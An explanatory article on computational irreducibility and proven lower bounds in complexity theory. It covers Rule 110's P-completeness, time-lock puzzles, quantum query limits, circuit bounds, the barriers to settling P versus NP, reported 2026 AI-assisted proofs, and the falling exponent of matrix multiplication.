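Zwirn acknowledges in a 2013 paper that a machine computing 3ⁿ can skip many of the smaller powers. He proposes other candidates for irreducibility, such as the number of Game of Life patterns, among the first n in some fixed list, that still have live cells after n steps. Nobody knows a general way to find that number except by running each pattern. Another candidate is the number of strings among the first n that belong to a given set. Whether this count is irreducible depends on the set, since a formula can count the strings of even length.

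When *Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) was published, nobody had proved that any function was irreducible under the definition. Zwirn called such proofs "currently out of reach" and described the existence of irreducible functions as an open mathematical problem. Rule 30 and Rule 110 remain plausible candidates, but the failure of the other three is a reason to be cautious about any list based on how a process looks.

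### Logical depth

Irreducibility is a property of a whole function. Charles Bennett proposed a measure for single strings, *logical depth*, which is roughly the time a universal machine takes to produce the string from its shortest program.

The measure uses only the shortest program, so storing the answer in advance can't make a deep string look shallow. A program that contains a string and prints it is slightly longer than the string, so it counts only if the string has no shorter description. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no shorter description, and printing them takes about a million steps, so they are shallow. A million zeros are also shallow, because their short program finishes quickly. A deep string has a short program that takes a long time to run.

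The first billion centre cells of Rule 30 might be an example. They fill 125 megabytes and look random, but a program of a few lines can generate them with about 5 × 10¹⁷ cell updates. If no comparably short program is much faster, the string is very deep. Depth measures the work of generating the string from its rule, even though someone who already has the file can copy it in about a billion steps.

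The shortest program might be slow even if one a few bits longer is fast. Bennett's full definition avoids this problem by using the fastest program that can't be shortened by more than a few bits. Bennett also derived a *slow growth law*, under which a fast program is very unlikely to turn a shallow string into a deep one.

No algorithm can calculate the depth of every string. Depth also doesn't measure how hard a yes-or-no question is, because a one-bit answer is never deep, even if it took decades of computation to find. Zwirn and Delahaye considered defining irreducibility by requiring the depth of the nth row to grow like n², but rejected the idea partly for this reason. They also objected that each row could have a different shortest program, whereas a shortcut has to be one program that works for every n.

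### Total work and serial depth

A process can take a lot of work and still finish quickly if many processors share it. *Life Without Death is P-complete* (2018) gives both the total work and the parallel running time for cellular automata. Predicting one cell of a d-dimensional automaton t steps ahead takes on the order of t^(d+1) updates on a single processor, or on the order of t rounds with a processor for every cell. For a row of cells and t = 1,000,000, that is about 10¹² updates or a million rounds.

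Those million rounds are the serial depth of direct simulation, but some automata can be computed in far fewer. Under Rule 90, a cell is black exactly when an odd number of certain cells in the starting row are black. By Lucas's theorem, a cell a million steps later depends on just 128 starting cells, because 1,000,000 has seven 1s in binary and 2⁷ is 128. Adding those 128 values in pairs takes seven rounds.

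The class **NC** contains the problems that a parallel computer can solve in a number of rounds below some fixed power of log n, using a number of processors below some fixed power of n. For an input of a million bits, log₂ n is about 20 and its square is about 400. Arithmetic on whole numbers, solving systems of linear equations, and predicting additive automata such as Rule 90 are all in NC, according to Wolfram's notes to *A New Kind of Science*. Every yes-or-no problem in NC is also in P, because one processor can do the work of all the others in turn.

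### P-completeness and Rule 110

A problem in P is *P-complete* if a fast parallel procedure can translate every other problem in P into it. If any P-complete problem were in NC, P and NC would be equal. The standard example is finding the output of a circuit of logic gates, given the circuit and its inputs. Each gate's output depends on the gates that feed it, and nobody knows a general way to avoid evaluating them in order when the circuit is deep.

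Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, proved that predicting t steps of Rule 110 is P-complete. Cook's proof that the rule is universal didn't establish this, because his construction slowed down the simulated machine exponentially. It relied on an older scheme that encoded a Turing machine's tape in unary, writing the number k as k marks, so a tape with 50 binary digits could need about 10¹⁵ marks. Neary and Woods found a more compact encoding that lets Rule 110 simulate t steps of a Turing machine in about t³ log t of its own steps. *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) reports a later improvement to t² log t.

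In their survey *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, Neary and Woods (2011) specify that t, the number of steps to predict, is part of the input and is written in unary. If t were written in binary, a 50-digit input could require 10¹⁵ steps, and direct simulation would no longer take polynomial time. They conclude that no polynomial amount of parallel hardware can predict Rule 110 in a number of rounds bounded by a power of log t unless P equals NC, which they say is widely believed to be false. Earlier proofs of this kind for one-dimensional, nearest-neighbour automata had needed rules with four or more colours.

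Even if P and NC differ, the theorem allows smaller speedups, such as a method that predicts a million steps of Rule 110 in a thousand rounds, the square root of the number of steps. The theorem is about prediction from arbitrary starting rows, so it also doesn't rule out a fast method for one particular row. Wolfram strongly suspected that predicting Rule 30 is outside NC too, but knew of no way to prove it.

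P-completeness doesn't give a lower bound on total work either. Evaluating a circuit is P-complete, but a single processor can evaluate a circuit of n gates in about n steps by taking the gates in order. That is hardly more than the time needed to read the circuit.

The efficient simulation does improve the lower bound on total work. Wolfram's argument that a universal automaton can't predict itself faster than it runs applies only to predictors that the automaton can emulate within T steps. With Cook's exponential slowdown, the argument ruled out only predictors that took about log T steps. With a slowdown of t² log t, it rules out predictors that take up to slightly fewer than √T steps. This lower bound is proven for the worst starting rows, but it is far below the order of T² updates that direct simulation takes.

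### Time-lock puzzles

Cryptographers use computations that seem to have no parallel shortcut. In 1996 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the *time-lock puzzle*, which hides a message until someone has computed for a long time. Using more computers shouldn't shorten the wait much.

To open a time-lock puzzle, the solver starts with 2 and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number N. The result, 2^(2^t) mod N, unlocks the message. Repeated squaring is the shortcut Wolfram describes for powers of 3, but the puzzle's exponent is so large that the shortcut still takes t squarings. Each squaring needs the result of the one before.

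The person who sets the puzzle can skip these steps. N is the product of two secret primes, p and q, and the setter, who knows them, can reduce the exponent of 2 modulo (p − 1)(q − 1) without changing the result modulo N. If p = 11, q = 23 and t = 1,000, then N is 253 and (p − 1)(q − 1) is 220. The exponent 2¹⁰⁰⁰ leaves a remainder of 56 when divided by 220, so the answer is 2⁵⁶ mod 253, or 163. This takes about 20 multiplications instead of 1,000 squarings. Without p and q, the solver has no known way to reduce the exponent, and finding them means factoring N.

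Rivest set a full-size puzzle in 1999 for MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. It required 79,685,186,856,218 squarings modulo a 2,048-bit number, and he expected it to take about 35 years, allowing for faster computers. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in April 2019 after running an ordinary processor for about three and a half years, averaging roughly 720,000 squarings a second. A second team was close to finishing, using specialised hardware that needed only about two months.

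Both used the same chain of squarings, so the large difference in time came from how fast each could do one squaring. Parallel hardware can speed up each squaring, because a chip can multiply many digits at once. A lower bound on serial depth therefore doesn't determine how many years the computation will take. No one has proved such a bound for these puzzles. Their security depends on factoring being hard and on nobody finding another way to skip the squarings.

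### What quantum machines change

A large enough quantum computer could open a time-lock puzzle quickly by factoring N with Shor's algorithm. For other problems, mathematicians have proved limits on how much quantum machines can help. Most of these proofs count only *queries*, the times an algorithm looks up part of its input, and not the rest of its computation.

Suppose one of N closed boxes contains a prize. An ordinary algorithm has to open about N/2 boxes on average. Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm needs about (π/4)√N quantum queries, or 785 for a million boxes. For a 3-SAT formula with 100 variables, it would need about 10¹⁵ queries instead of a search through 10³⁰ combinations.

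Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved that no quantum algorithm can improve on √N queries by more than a constant factor. Each quantum query spreads a total probability of 1 across the N boxes, so after T queries some box has received a total of at most T/N. Quantum states depend on amplitudes, whose squares are probabilities, so putting the prize in that box changes the final state by at most about 2T/√N. If T is much smaller than √N, the algorithm can't reliably detect the prize. The proof doesn't cover algorithms that use a formula's structure to avoid testing combinations one by one.

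Grover's algorithm also has to make its queries one after another. If a million quantum computers split the boxes equally, the search finishes only a thousand times faster, whereas a million ordinary computers would make an ordinary search a million times faster. Christof Zalka proved that no other way of dividing the quantum search does substantially better.

For some questions, quantum algorithms can't achieve even a square-root speedup. Robert Beals and colleagues proved in 1998 that if a quantum algorithm makes T queries, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits. Determining whether n bits contain an odd number of 1s requires a polynomial of degree n, so a quantum algorithm needs at least n/2 queries, compared with n for an ordinary algorithm.

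Dominic Berry, Graeme Ahokas, Richard Cleve and Barry Sanders used this limit to prove a quantum counterpart of irreducibility. A quantum system's *Hamiltonian* describes how the system changes over time. To *fast-forward* the system is to simulate it for time t in far fewer than t steps. This is easy for a spin that turns at a constant rate, because one can calculate the total angle and turn the spin once. But they constructed a system that computes whether n hidden bits contain an odd number of 1s, in a time proportional to n. A general method for simulating time t in far fewer than t queries would break the n/2 limit, so no such method exists.

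In 2017, Yosi Atia and Dorit Aharonov showed that several kinds of quantum systems can be fast-forwarded exponentially, including some whose local interactions commute, meaning that their order doesn't matter. They also proved that exponential fast-forwarding for a broad class of Hamiltonians would let quantum computers solve in polynomial time every problem that an ordinary computer can solve with polynomial memory. Such a problem can take exponentially many steps, and a Hamiltonian can carry them out one after another, so fast-forwarding it would skip nearly all of them. Complexity theorists don't expect quantum computers to be that powerful, but this hasn't been proved, so the limit is conditional, unlike the one based on queries.

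Those limits concern the hardest inputs. In 2009 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked what happens on most inputs, and conjectured that any polynomial like the ones in Beals's theorem depends noticeably on at least one bit. Under their conjecture, if a polynomial p of degree d turns n bits into a number between 0 and 1, and its variance over random inputs stays above some constant, then some bit has an influence of at least 1 over a fixed power of d. A bit's influence measures how much p typically changes when that bit flips. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the startup Physical Superintelligence announced in November 2026 that it had used AI to prove the conjecture, with a lower bound on the influence of about 1/d⁶.

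The theorem gives an ordinary computer a way to imitate a quantum algorithm that makes T queries. The computer starts with the algorithm's polynomial, looks up the input bit that influences it most, and substitutes that bit's value. It repeats this until the polynomial hardly varies. The polynomial's value is then close to the quantum algorithm's probability of answering "yes". This method works on most inputs, and the number of look-ups is at most polynomial in T. So for yes-or-no questions about random data, quantum computers can't reduce the number of queries by more than a polynomial factor on most inputs.

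Aaronson emphasises how narrow this class of speed-ups is, and had expected it to be empty. Shor's algorithm is unaffected because it finds a repeating pattern in data that is far from random. Simulating chemistry on a quantum computer generally doesn't involve queries of this type. The restriction to yes-or-no questions matters even with random data. In 2022 Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found a problem where the task is to produce a solution that a computer can check, and quantum algorithms need exponentially fewer queries than classical ones to solve it.

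## Minimum costs that can be proved, and problems that have none

Nobody has proved that Rule 30 or any other natural candidate is irreducible, but mathematicians have known since the 1960s that some problems require a large amount of computation. For almost any limit on the number of steps, there is a problem that some program can solve within that limit but no program can solve within a much smaller one. In the same decade, the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that other problems have no fastest program, because any program that solves one of them can be replaced by a far faster one. These problems still have lower bounds on the number of steps, but no program's running time can count as the minimum.

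### Lower bounds of almost any height

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the *time hierarchy theorem* in 1965 using *diagonalisation*, a technique that Georg Cantor introduced in 1891 to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. The argument against fast predictors of universal automata was similar, and used a program that did the opposite of one predictor's forecast. The proof of the time hierarchy theorem uses a single program whose answer differs from that of each fast program on at least one input.

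Suppose a program D receives the text of another program, M, followed by padding that brings the whole input to length n. D runs M on this same input and stops after n³ steps of its own. It answers "no" if M has answered "yes" by then, and "yes" otherwise. Running D therefore determines its answer on any input of length n within about n³ steps.

Suppose some program M solved that problem in 100n² steps. D could imitate M in some multiple of n² log n steps, which is less than n³ once the padding is long enough. D would therefore reach M's answer to an input containing M's own text and give the opposite answer. So M gets that input wrong, and the same argument works for any constant in place of 100.

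On a Turing machine with several tapes, the same argument shows that f(n) steps are enough to solve some problem that g(n) steps can't, if g(n) log g(n) grows more slowly than f(n). Some problems therefore take more than n² steps, some more than n¹⁰⁰ and some more than 2ⁿ. The machine must also be able to compute f(n) quickly enough to stop on time, which excludes some strange budgets. Boris Trakhtenbrot and Allan Borodin independently found budgets t(n) for which increasing the limit from t(n) steps to 2^(t(n)) makes no additional problems solvable.

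D's problem is of no interest in itself, but mathematicians can use it to prove minimums for more familiar problems by translating it into them, as they do in NP-completeness proofs. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that positions in n-by-n chess, with no limit on the length of a game, can encode any problem that a machine solves in exponential time. Deciding who wins from such a position therefore takes exponential time, and the proof doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin had already proved a higher bound in 1974 for *Presburger arithmetic*, which consists of statements about whole numbers that use addition but not multiplication. Any program that decides whether these statements are true needs at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some statements of length n, for some constant c above zero.

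Software engineers use Presburger arithmetic to check programs, so Wolfram looks too pessimistic in writing in 2002 that finding useful examples of functions that need at least this much computation had seemed essentially impossible. He considers some of these bounds exponential only in appearance, because a short expression can specify a huge number of repetitions. But the expression is all that someone has to write down to pose the problem, so its length is a reasonable measure of the input.

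The same approach doesn't work for 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula can express any problem whose "yes" answers have short certificates, and D's answers don't seem to have any. No one knows a much better way to check an answer than running M.

### Problems with no best program

A Turing machine never has an exact minimum number of steps for a long computation, because we can always give it a larger alphabet. If one symbol stands for the contents of ten squares, the machine can do several old steps in each new one. Hartmanis and Stearns used this to show that constant-factor speed-ups are nearly always possible, though the faster machine needs a much bigger table of rules.

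Blum's 1967 *speed-up theorem* concerns much larger gains. It shows that there is a problem for which every program can be replaced by one that takes at most the logarithm of its number of steps, on all but finitely many inputs. Where the original program takes 2^1000 steps, the new one takes at most 1,000. The new program can be replaced in the same way, and so on without end. The gains can't continue forever on any single input. Each new program is faster than the previous one only from some input onwards, and that starting point keeps moving further out.

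Blum's proof is another diagonalisation. Number all possible programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and take a function h that grows extremely fast, with h(n + 1) = 2^h(n). Starting from h(0) = 1, its values are 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and then a number with 19,729 digits. The correct answers to inputs 1, 2, 3, ... are then fixed in order, as follows:

1. At input n, find the lowest-numbered program i, with i no greater than n, that nobody has crossed off yet and that answers within h(n − i) steps.
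2. Cross that program off, and make the correct answer the opposite of the one it gave.
3. If there is no such program, make the correct answer "no".

If program i solves this problem, it must never be crossed off, so it has to take more than h(n − i) steps on all but finitely many inputs. This requirement is weaker for programs with higher numbers. A new program can therefore store a table of what happens to the first k programs, each of which is crossed off at most once, and run only programs numbered k and above, with budgets of at most h(n − k). Raising k by one cuts the largest budget to its logarithm, and there is no limit on k.

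The faster programs exist, but writing one requires knowing which of the first k programs will ever be crossed off. Blum proved in 1971 that no general procedure can turn a program for a function into one that is significantly faster on all but finitely many inputs.

This problem still has an enormous lower bound. For any fixed i, n − i is eventually larger than n/2, so every program takes more than h(n/2) steps on large enough inputs. But no program's running time comes close to any lower bound, because a far faster program always exists. Blum constructed the problem to have speed-ups this large, and nobody has found an everyday problem that does.

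For problems with checkable answers, Leonid Levin showed in 1973 that a best method exists, up to a constant factor. To find a solution to a 3-SAT formula, Levin's method runs all programs side by side, giving half the time to the first, a quarter to the next and so on, and checks their outputs. If program number 20 would find a solution in T steps, the method takes about a million times T steps, plus the time for checking. That factor of a million depends on the program, not on the formula. So no other method can beat Levin's by more than a constant factor on formulas that have a solution, but people still don't know how long Levin's method takes.

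### Counting the possible answers

Having to write out the answer can set a higher minimum than having to read the input. A program that lists every subset of 40 items has to print about a trillion of them. Finding the largest of n numbers by comparing pairs takes at least n − 1 comparisons, because each comparison can rule out only one number and all but the largest must be ruled out. Going through the list and keeping track of the largest number so far takes exactly n − 1, so this minimum is exact.

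Sorting requires more comparisons, because a sorting method has to distinguish all the possible starting orders. Five different numbers can come in 5! = 120 orders. Each comparison has two outcomes, so six comparisons can lead to at most 2⁶ = 64 different results. The method would then rearrange at least two of the 120 orders in the same way, and sort at least one of them incorrectly. Seven comparisons allow 128 results, so the minimum from this argument is seven, which is log₂ 120 (about 6.91) rounded up.

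Seven comparisons are enough to sort five numbers. The first two compare a with b and c with d, and the third compares the larger numbers from each pair. If those are b and d, and d is greater than b, then a < b < d and c < d. Two more comparisons place the fifth number, e, among a, b and d, starting with b. Apart from c, at most three numbers are below d, so the last two comparisons can place c among them.

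Sorting n items by comparison takes at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, or roughly n log₂ n − 1.44n. For a million items, that is about 18.49 million. Merge sort uses at most 18.95 million, so no comparison method can improve on its worst case by more than about 2.5%. The bound isn't always exact. For 12 items it gives 29, but Mark Wells found by computer in 1965 that the true minimum is 30.

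This bound applies only to methods that learn about the items by comparing them. A teacher can sort a million exam papers marked from 0 to 100 without comparing any two, by putting each paper in the pile for its mark and then stacking the 101 piles in order.

In 1949, Claude Shannon showed by counting that most functions need enormous Boolean circuits. A function of n bits assigns 0 or 1 to each of 2ⁿ inputs, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions. For 20 bits, that is 2^1,048,576. In a circuit with s gates, each gate applies one of 16 operations to two inputs, which can be any of the n original bits or the outputs of other gates. There are therefore at most (16(n + s)²)^s such circuits. For 20 bits and 30,000 gates, this is about 2^1,012,418. Even if every circuit computed a different function, fewer than one function in 2^36,000 would have a circuit that small.

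For large n, this argument shows that nearly all functions need about 2ⁿ/n gates, and Oleg Lupanov proved in 1958 that slightly more than that is always enough. Most functions of 100 bits need roughly 10²⁸ gates, but the argument doesn't identify any of them. A function picked at random would almost certainly need that many, though just writing it down would take 2¹⁰⁰ bits.

### Weak bounds for particular circuits

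Complexity theorists call a function *explicit* if it has a short definition that makes it reasonably easy to compute or check. For explicit functions, the best lower bounds on unrestricted circuits are tiny compared with Shannon's. Until November 2026, the record was about 3.1 gates per input bit, which Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang proved in 2022. For 1,000 input bits, that is about 3,100 gates, while most functions of 1,000 bits need about 10²⁹⁸.

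Proofs of this kind remove the gates a few at a time. If an AND gate has an input fixed at 0, it always outputs 0, so one can delete it and simplify the gates it feeds. Suppose fixing one well-chosen input always removes at least three gates and leaves a function of the other inputs that is still hard. Repeating this for nearly all n inputs shows that the circuit had at least about 3n gates. Norbert Blum proved a bound of 3n this way in 1984, and raising it to 3.1n took 38 years. Li and Yang's functions stay unpredictable even when the inputs must satisfy many linear equations.

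On 24 November 2026 OpenAI posted a proof about *element distinctness*, the problem of deciding whether every entry in a list is different. The proof implies that circuits for this problem need more than any constant number of gates per bit. OpenAI wrote the part about a special type of network in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, but gave the translation to ordinary circuits only in prose. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) supplies that translation in Lean. It turns a circuit with n inputs and s gates into a network with at most n + 3s + 2 nodes, so a minimum size for the network implies one for the circuit.

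For a list of 2^w entries of 2w bits each, n bits in total, the circuit needs more than (n·w^η − 3n)/4 gates once w is large enough, where η is a positive constant. This bound grows like n(log n)^η. Sorting the list and comparing neighbours takes at most about n log n gates, so the two bounds are fairly close. According to Go Check Yourself, the complexity theorists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams described the linear bound as a long-standing barrier in the field.

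Nobody knows the value of η, because OpenAI's proof only derives a contradiction from assuming that no such constant exists. If η were 0.1, the formula would overtake 3.1 gates per bit only when w exceeded 750 billion, and the list would have 2^(750 billion) entries. The result matters a great deal for the theory, but it doesn't raise the proven minimum for any circuit that someone might build. It also doesn't help settle P versus NP, because element distinctness can be solved in polynomial time. A proof that used circuits to separate P from NP would have to show that some NP problem needs more gates than any polynomial.

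Stronger bounds exist for restricted circuits. In the 1980s mathematicians proved that a circuit with any fixed number of layers needs exponentially many AND, OR and NOT gates to compute whether its input has an odd number of 1s. Alexander Razborov proved in 1985 that a circuit without NOT gates needs more than polynomial size to find large groups of mutually connected points in a network. For three-layer circuits with n inputs, the best lower bounds for explicit functions stayed near 2^√n for a long time. *OpenAI Math Collection*, a catalogue of theory results that OpenAI released in October 2026, includes a paper that improves the exponent beyond √n.

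### Satisfiability with little memory

On a random-access machine with unlimited memory, nobody has ruled out a linear-time algorithm for satisfiability. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Lance Fortnow advised people hoping to settle P versus NP to first try to prove that satisfiability has no quadratic-time algorithm. He expected them to fail at that too.

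Limiting the memory makes a proof possible. Ryan Williams showed in 2007 that an algorithm whose memory grows more slowly than every fixed power of n, even n^0.001, needs at least about n^1.80 steps to decide satisfiability (the exact exponent is 2cos(π/7)).

The proof assumes that a faster algorithm exists and derives a contradiction. A computation that uses little memory can be split into segments by guessing the contents of the memory at each cut. Each segment can then be checked without running the others. This shortens the computation, but it now contains a guess followed by a check of every segment. The assumed satisfiability algorithm can replace those guesses and checks with ordinary steps, with only a modest increase in running time. The right sequence of these moves produces a machine faster than a hierarchy theorem allows. Sam Buss and Williams later proved that no sequence of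 such moves can push the exponent higher, so improving the bound will require another idea.

In 2025 Williams also showed that any computation taking t steps on a multi-tape Turing machine can be done with about √(t log t) squares of memory. A hierarchy theorem for memory then implies that some problems solvable with memory proportional to n take nearly n² steps. *OpenAI Math Collection* lists a simulation for one-tape machines that needs only about t^(2/5) squares. By the same reasoning, some of these problems take nearly n^2.5 steps on a one-tape machine.

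### Why the known methods fall short

Three theorems explain why the usual techniques have not settled P versus NP. They establish limits on methods of proof but do not indicate whether P equals NP.

Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay found the *relativisation* barrier in 1975. They considered machines with access to an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers any question of a certain type in one step. The proof of the time hierarchy theorem still works if D and M can both consult the same oracle, since D can pass M's questions on. Most proofs in which one machine imitates another have this property. But Baker, Gill and Solovay constructed one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different. A proof that works with every oracle therefore can't settle whether P equals NP, because its conclusion would be false for one of these two oracles.

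The oracle that separates P from NP is much like the set of closed boxes in quantum search. For each length n, it accepts at most one string of n bits, and the problem is to decide whether it accepts any. Someone who has the string can confirm it with one query, but a program without it may have to try nearly all 2ⁿ strings. The oracle that makes P and NP equal can solve any problem that takes polynomial memory. Searching through all possible certificates takes only polynomial memory, so a machine with this oracle can get the result with one query.

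In 1994 Razborov and Steven Rudich identified a second barrier, *natural proofs*. Most proofs of circuit bounds find a property that no function computed by small circuits has. They noticed that the property usually holds for a large share of all functions, and that a program can test for it in time polynomial in the size of the function's full table of answers. But cryptographers believe that some small circuits produce tables no fast program can distinguish from random ones. A test for the property would distinguish them, because random tables often have the property and tables from small circuits never do. So if the cryptographers are right, no proof of this type can show that a problem needs circuits larger than every polynomial.

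Unlike relativisation, this barrier depends on an unproved assumption. It implies that if certain problems are hard enough, proving hardness becomes difficult. The October refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which had proposed a minimum running time for 3-SAT, doesn't remove the barrier because the new algorithm is still much too slow to break the tables that the argument needs.

By the early 1990s theorists had found a way past relativisation by converting logical formulas into polynomials. The formula "x and y" becomes xy, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. The polynomials agree with the formulas when x and y are 0 or 1, but one can also evaluate them at 2 or 17, which often exposes errors that don't show up at 0 and 1. Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed in 2008 that this isn't enough to settle P versus NP. They let machines consult a polynomial version of an oracle as well as the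 oracle itself. The new proofs still worked, but some oracles made P equal to NP and others made them different. This third barrier, *algebrisation*, rules out proofs that combine only imitation, diagonalisation and this use of polynomials.

A proof can avoid all three barriers by combining techniques. In 2010 Williams designed an algorithm that tests whether certain restricted circuits can ever output 1, slightly faster than trying every input. If small circuits of this type could solve every problem whose certificates take exponential time to check, the algorithm would speed up those checks more than a hierarchy theorem permits, so some of those problems have no such circuits. The proof relies on how particular circuits work, so it doesn't carry over to oracles, and it uses diagonalisation to target one problem rather than relying on a property of most functions.

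### Where P versus NP stands

A proof that P and NP differ would rule out only polynomial-time methods for 3-SAT, so it might not imply that the problem takes much compute. For example, the function n^(log₂ log₂ n) eventually exceeds every polynomial, but at n = 1,000,000 it is below n⁵.

No proof that P equals NP, or that it doesn't, had appeared by 28 November 2026, when Basu and Sabin (2026) reported in Axios's *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* on speculation that some discoveries were too dangerous to publish. Complexity theorists disagree about how soon a proof might come. Early that month, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the problem needs new techniques that AI won't find on its own, but admitted having given up on predicting what AI would prove next. On 24 November, after Anthropic and OpenAI had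 each proved that VP and VNP, algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different, Fortnow still called a solution to P versus NP "far out of reach for man or machine" in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

Aaronson drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same result. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), he wrote that he had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% when the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, then raised it to 96% after the VP result. One day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far away. By then OpenAI had also proved a lower bound for matrix multiplication, which he had never expected to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Bill Gasarch admits he had never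 considered that someone might prove one.

How much the new techniques help with P versus NP depends largely on whether they extend to Boolean circuits. The VP proofs use diagonalisation, and Aaronson thinks this is how they avoid the natural proofs barrier. Fortnow points out that the proofs apply only to circuits that add and multiply, which could be much weaker than circuits that work on bits. His objection is sound, but theorists have recently been surprised by what can be proved, which is a reason to doubt any confident estimate of how long P versus NP will take.

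Confidence that P ≠ NP rests on less formal evidence. Gasarch gave reasons for it in the draft in which he defended the 3SUM conjecture. One reason was that satisfiability is NP-complete, which he found more persuasive than the long failure to find a fast algorithm for the problem. He regretted having no comparable argument for the 3SUM conjecture, which later proved false.

In October 2026, the number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman took the existence of proofs that are hard to find but easy to check as a strong hint that P ≠ NP, 凤凰网 reported. An OpenAI model had written an eight-page proof ruling out Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions that had troubled number theorists for decades, and mathematicians soon cut it to five pages. The hint seems weak, because P versus NP concerns the best possible search method, and human mathematicians' failure to find a short proof is little evidence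 about that, especially when a machine then found one.

The public attempt to settle the question with AI agents began on 22 November. Brilliant, a company that makes design software, runs it, and accepts a proof only if Lean confirms that it establishes exactly the recorded statement. About twenty hours after the start, the site listed 117 agents, 457 checked lemmas and five refuted claims, according to Maier. Some agents look only for counterexamples, while others compare each proposed approach with the three barriers. Lean doesn't check those comparisons, so an agent could wrongly dismiss a good idea or approve a hopeless one.

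The lemmas were small. One showed that in a smallest possible circuit, a certain kind of internal wire can feed at most two gates. None of the six approaches had reached any of its larger milestones. Maier argued that the number of lemmas doesn't measure progress, and that a better lower bound for some type of circuit would show it better. OpenAI's bound for element distinctness, posted two days after the site opened, is a result of that kind, though it came from a separate project.

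One of the six lines of attack looks for a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem, which would prove that P = NP. It had produced three refuted claims and no checked results. The project would withhold such an algorithm because it could break much of the encryption in use. Aaronson is virtually certain that AI companies already hold unpublished results affecting cryptography, but doesn't know what they are. If a company found a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, which is NP-complete, the public might not hear about it for some time.

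## Exact minimum costs in arithmetic: matrices, Fourier transforms and the permanent

Sorting is one of the few useful tasks for which mathematicians know almost exactly how much computation is required. In November 2026 they also learned how fast the minimum computation for matrix multiplication grows with the size of the matrices. Researchers had been finding faster methods since 1969, but the improvements kept getting smaller. In October 2026 OpenAI published a much faster method, and seven weeks later it published a proof that no method can have a lower exponent in its growth rate.

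A *matrix* is a rectangular table of numbers. To find each entry in the product of two matrices, one multiplies a row of the first by a column of the second, entry by entry, and adds up the results. For two n-by-n matrices, the schoolbook method uses n multiplications for each of the n² entries, or n³ in total. Most of the operations in neural networks come from matrix products.

### Seven multiplications instead of eight

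The schoolbook method takes eight multiplications for a pair of 2-by-2 matrices, which Pietraho (2022), in *Fast matrix multiplication*, writes out in full. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to use only seven. If the first matrix has a and b in its top row and c and d below, and the second has e and f above g and h, the seven products are:

```
m1 = (a + d)(e + h)        m5 = (a + b)h
m2 = (c + d)e              m6 = (c − a)(e + f)
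m3 = a(f − h)              m7 = (b − d)(g + h)
m4 = d(g − e)
```

Adding and subtracting them gives the four entries of the answer:

```
top left    = m1 + m4 − m5 + m7      top right    = m3 + m5
bottom left = m2 + m4                bottom right = m1 − m2 + m3 + m6
```

With 1, 2, 3, 4 in the first matrix and 5, 6, 7, 8 in the second, the products are 65, 35, −2, 8, 24, 22 and −30. The top left entry is 65 + 8 − 24 − 30 = 19, which matches 1 × 5 + 2 × 7.

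Strassen's method needs 18 additions and subtractions where the ordinary one needs four, so it isn't worth using for 2-by-2 matrices of numbers. But its formulas never swap the order of two factors, so the eight letters can also stand for blocks of a larger matrix. Multiplying two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices then takes seven products of 512-by-512 blocks, each of those takes seven products of 256-by-256 blocks, and so on. Ten rounds of this lead to 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, multiplications of single numbers instead of 1.07 billion. With additions and subtractions included, the total is 1.97 billion operations instead of 2.15 billion, a saving of only about 8%. The saving grows with the matrix size n, because the number of multiplications grows like n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.81, instead of n³.

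### How the exponent fell

Researchers measure progress by the *exponent of matrix multiplication*, written ω. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) defines ω as the infimum of all powers ρ for which some method multiplies two n × n matrices in O(n^ρ) arithmetic operations. Strassen's method shows that ω is at most 2.81, and ω is at least 2 because every method has to produce n² entries.

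Nesting turns any method for multiplying small matrices into one for large matrices, as Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) explains. For example, multiplying 3-by-3 matrices with 21 multiplications would give an exponent of log₃ 21, or about 2.77. With 22 multiplications, the exponent would be higher than Strassen's.

| Date | Upper bound on ω | Found by | Growth in cost when n doubles |
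|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | 3 | schoolbook method | 8.00 times |
| 1969 | 2.808 | Strassen | 7.00 times |
| 1981 | 2.522 | Schönhage | 5.74 times |
| 1990 | 2.376 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 5.19 times |
| August 2026 | 2.3712 | Google DeepMind | 5.17 times |
| September 2026 | 2.258 | OpenAI | 4.78 times |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | OpenAI | 4.76 times |

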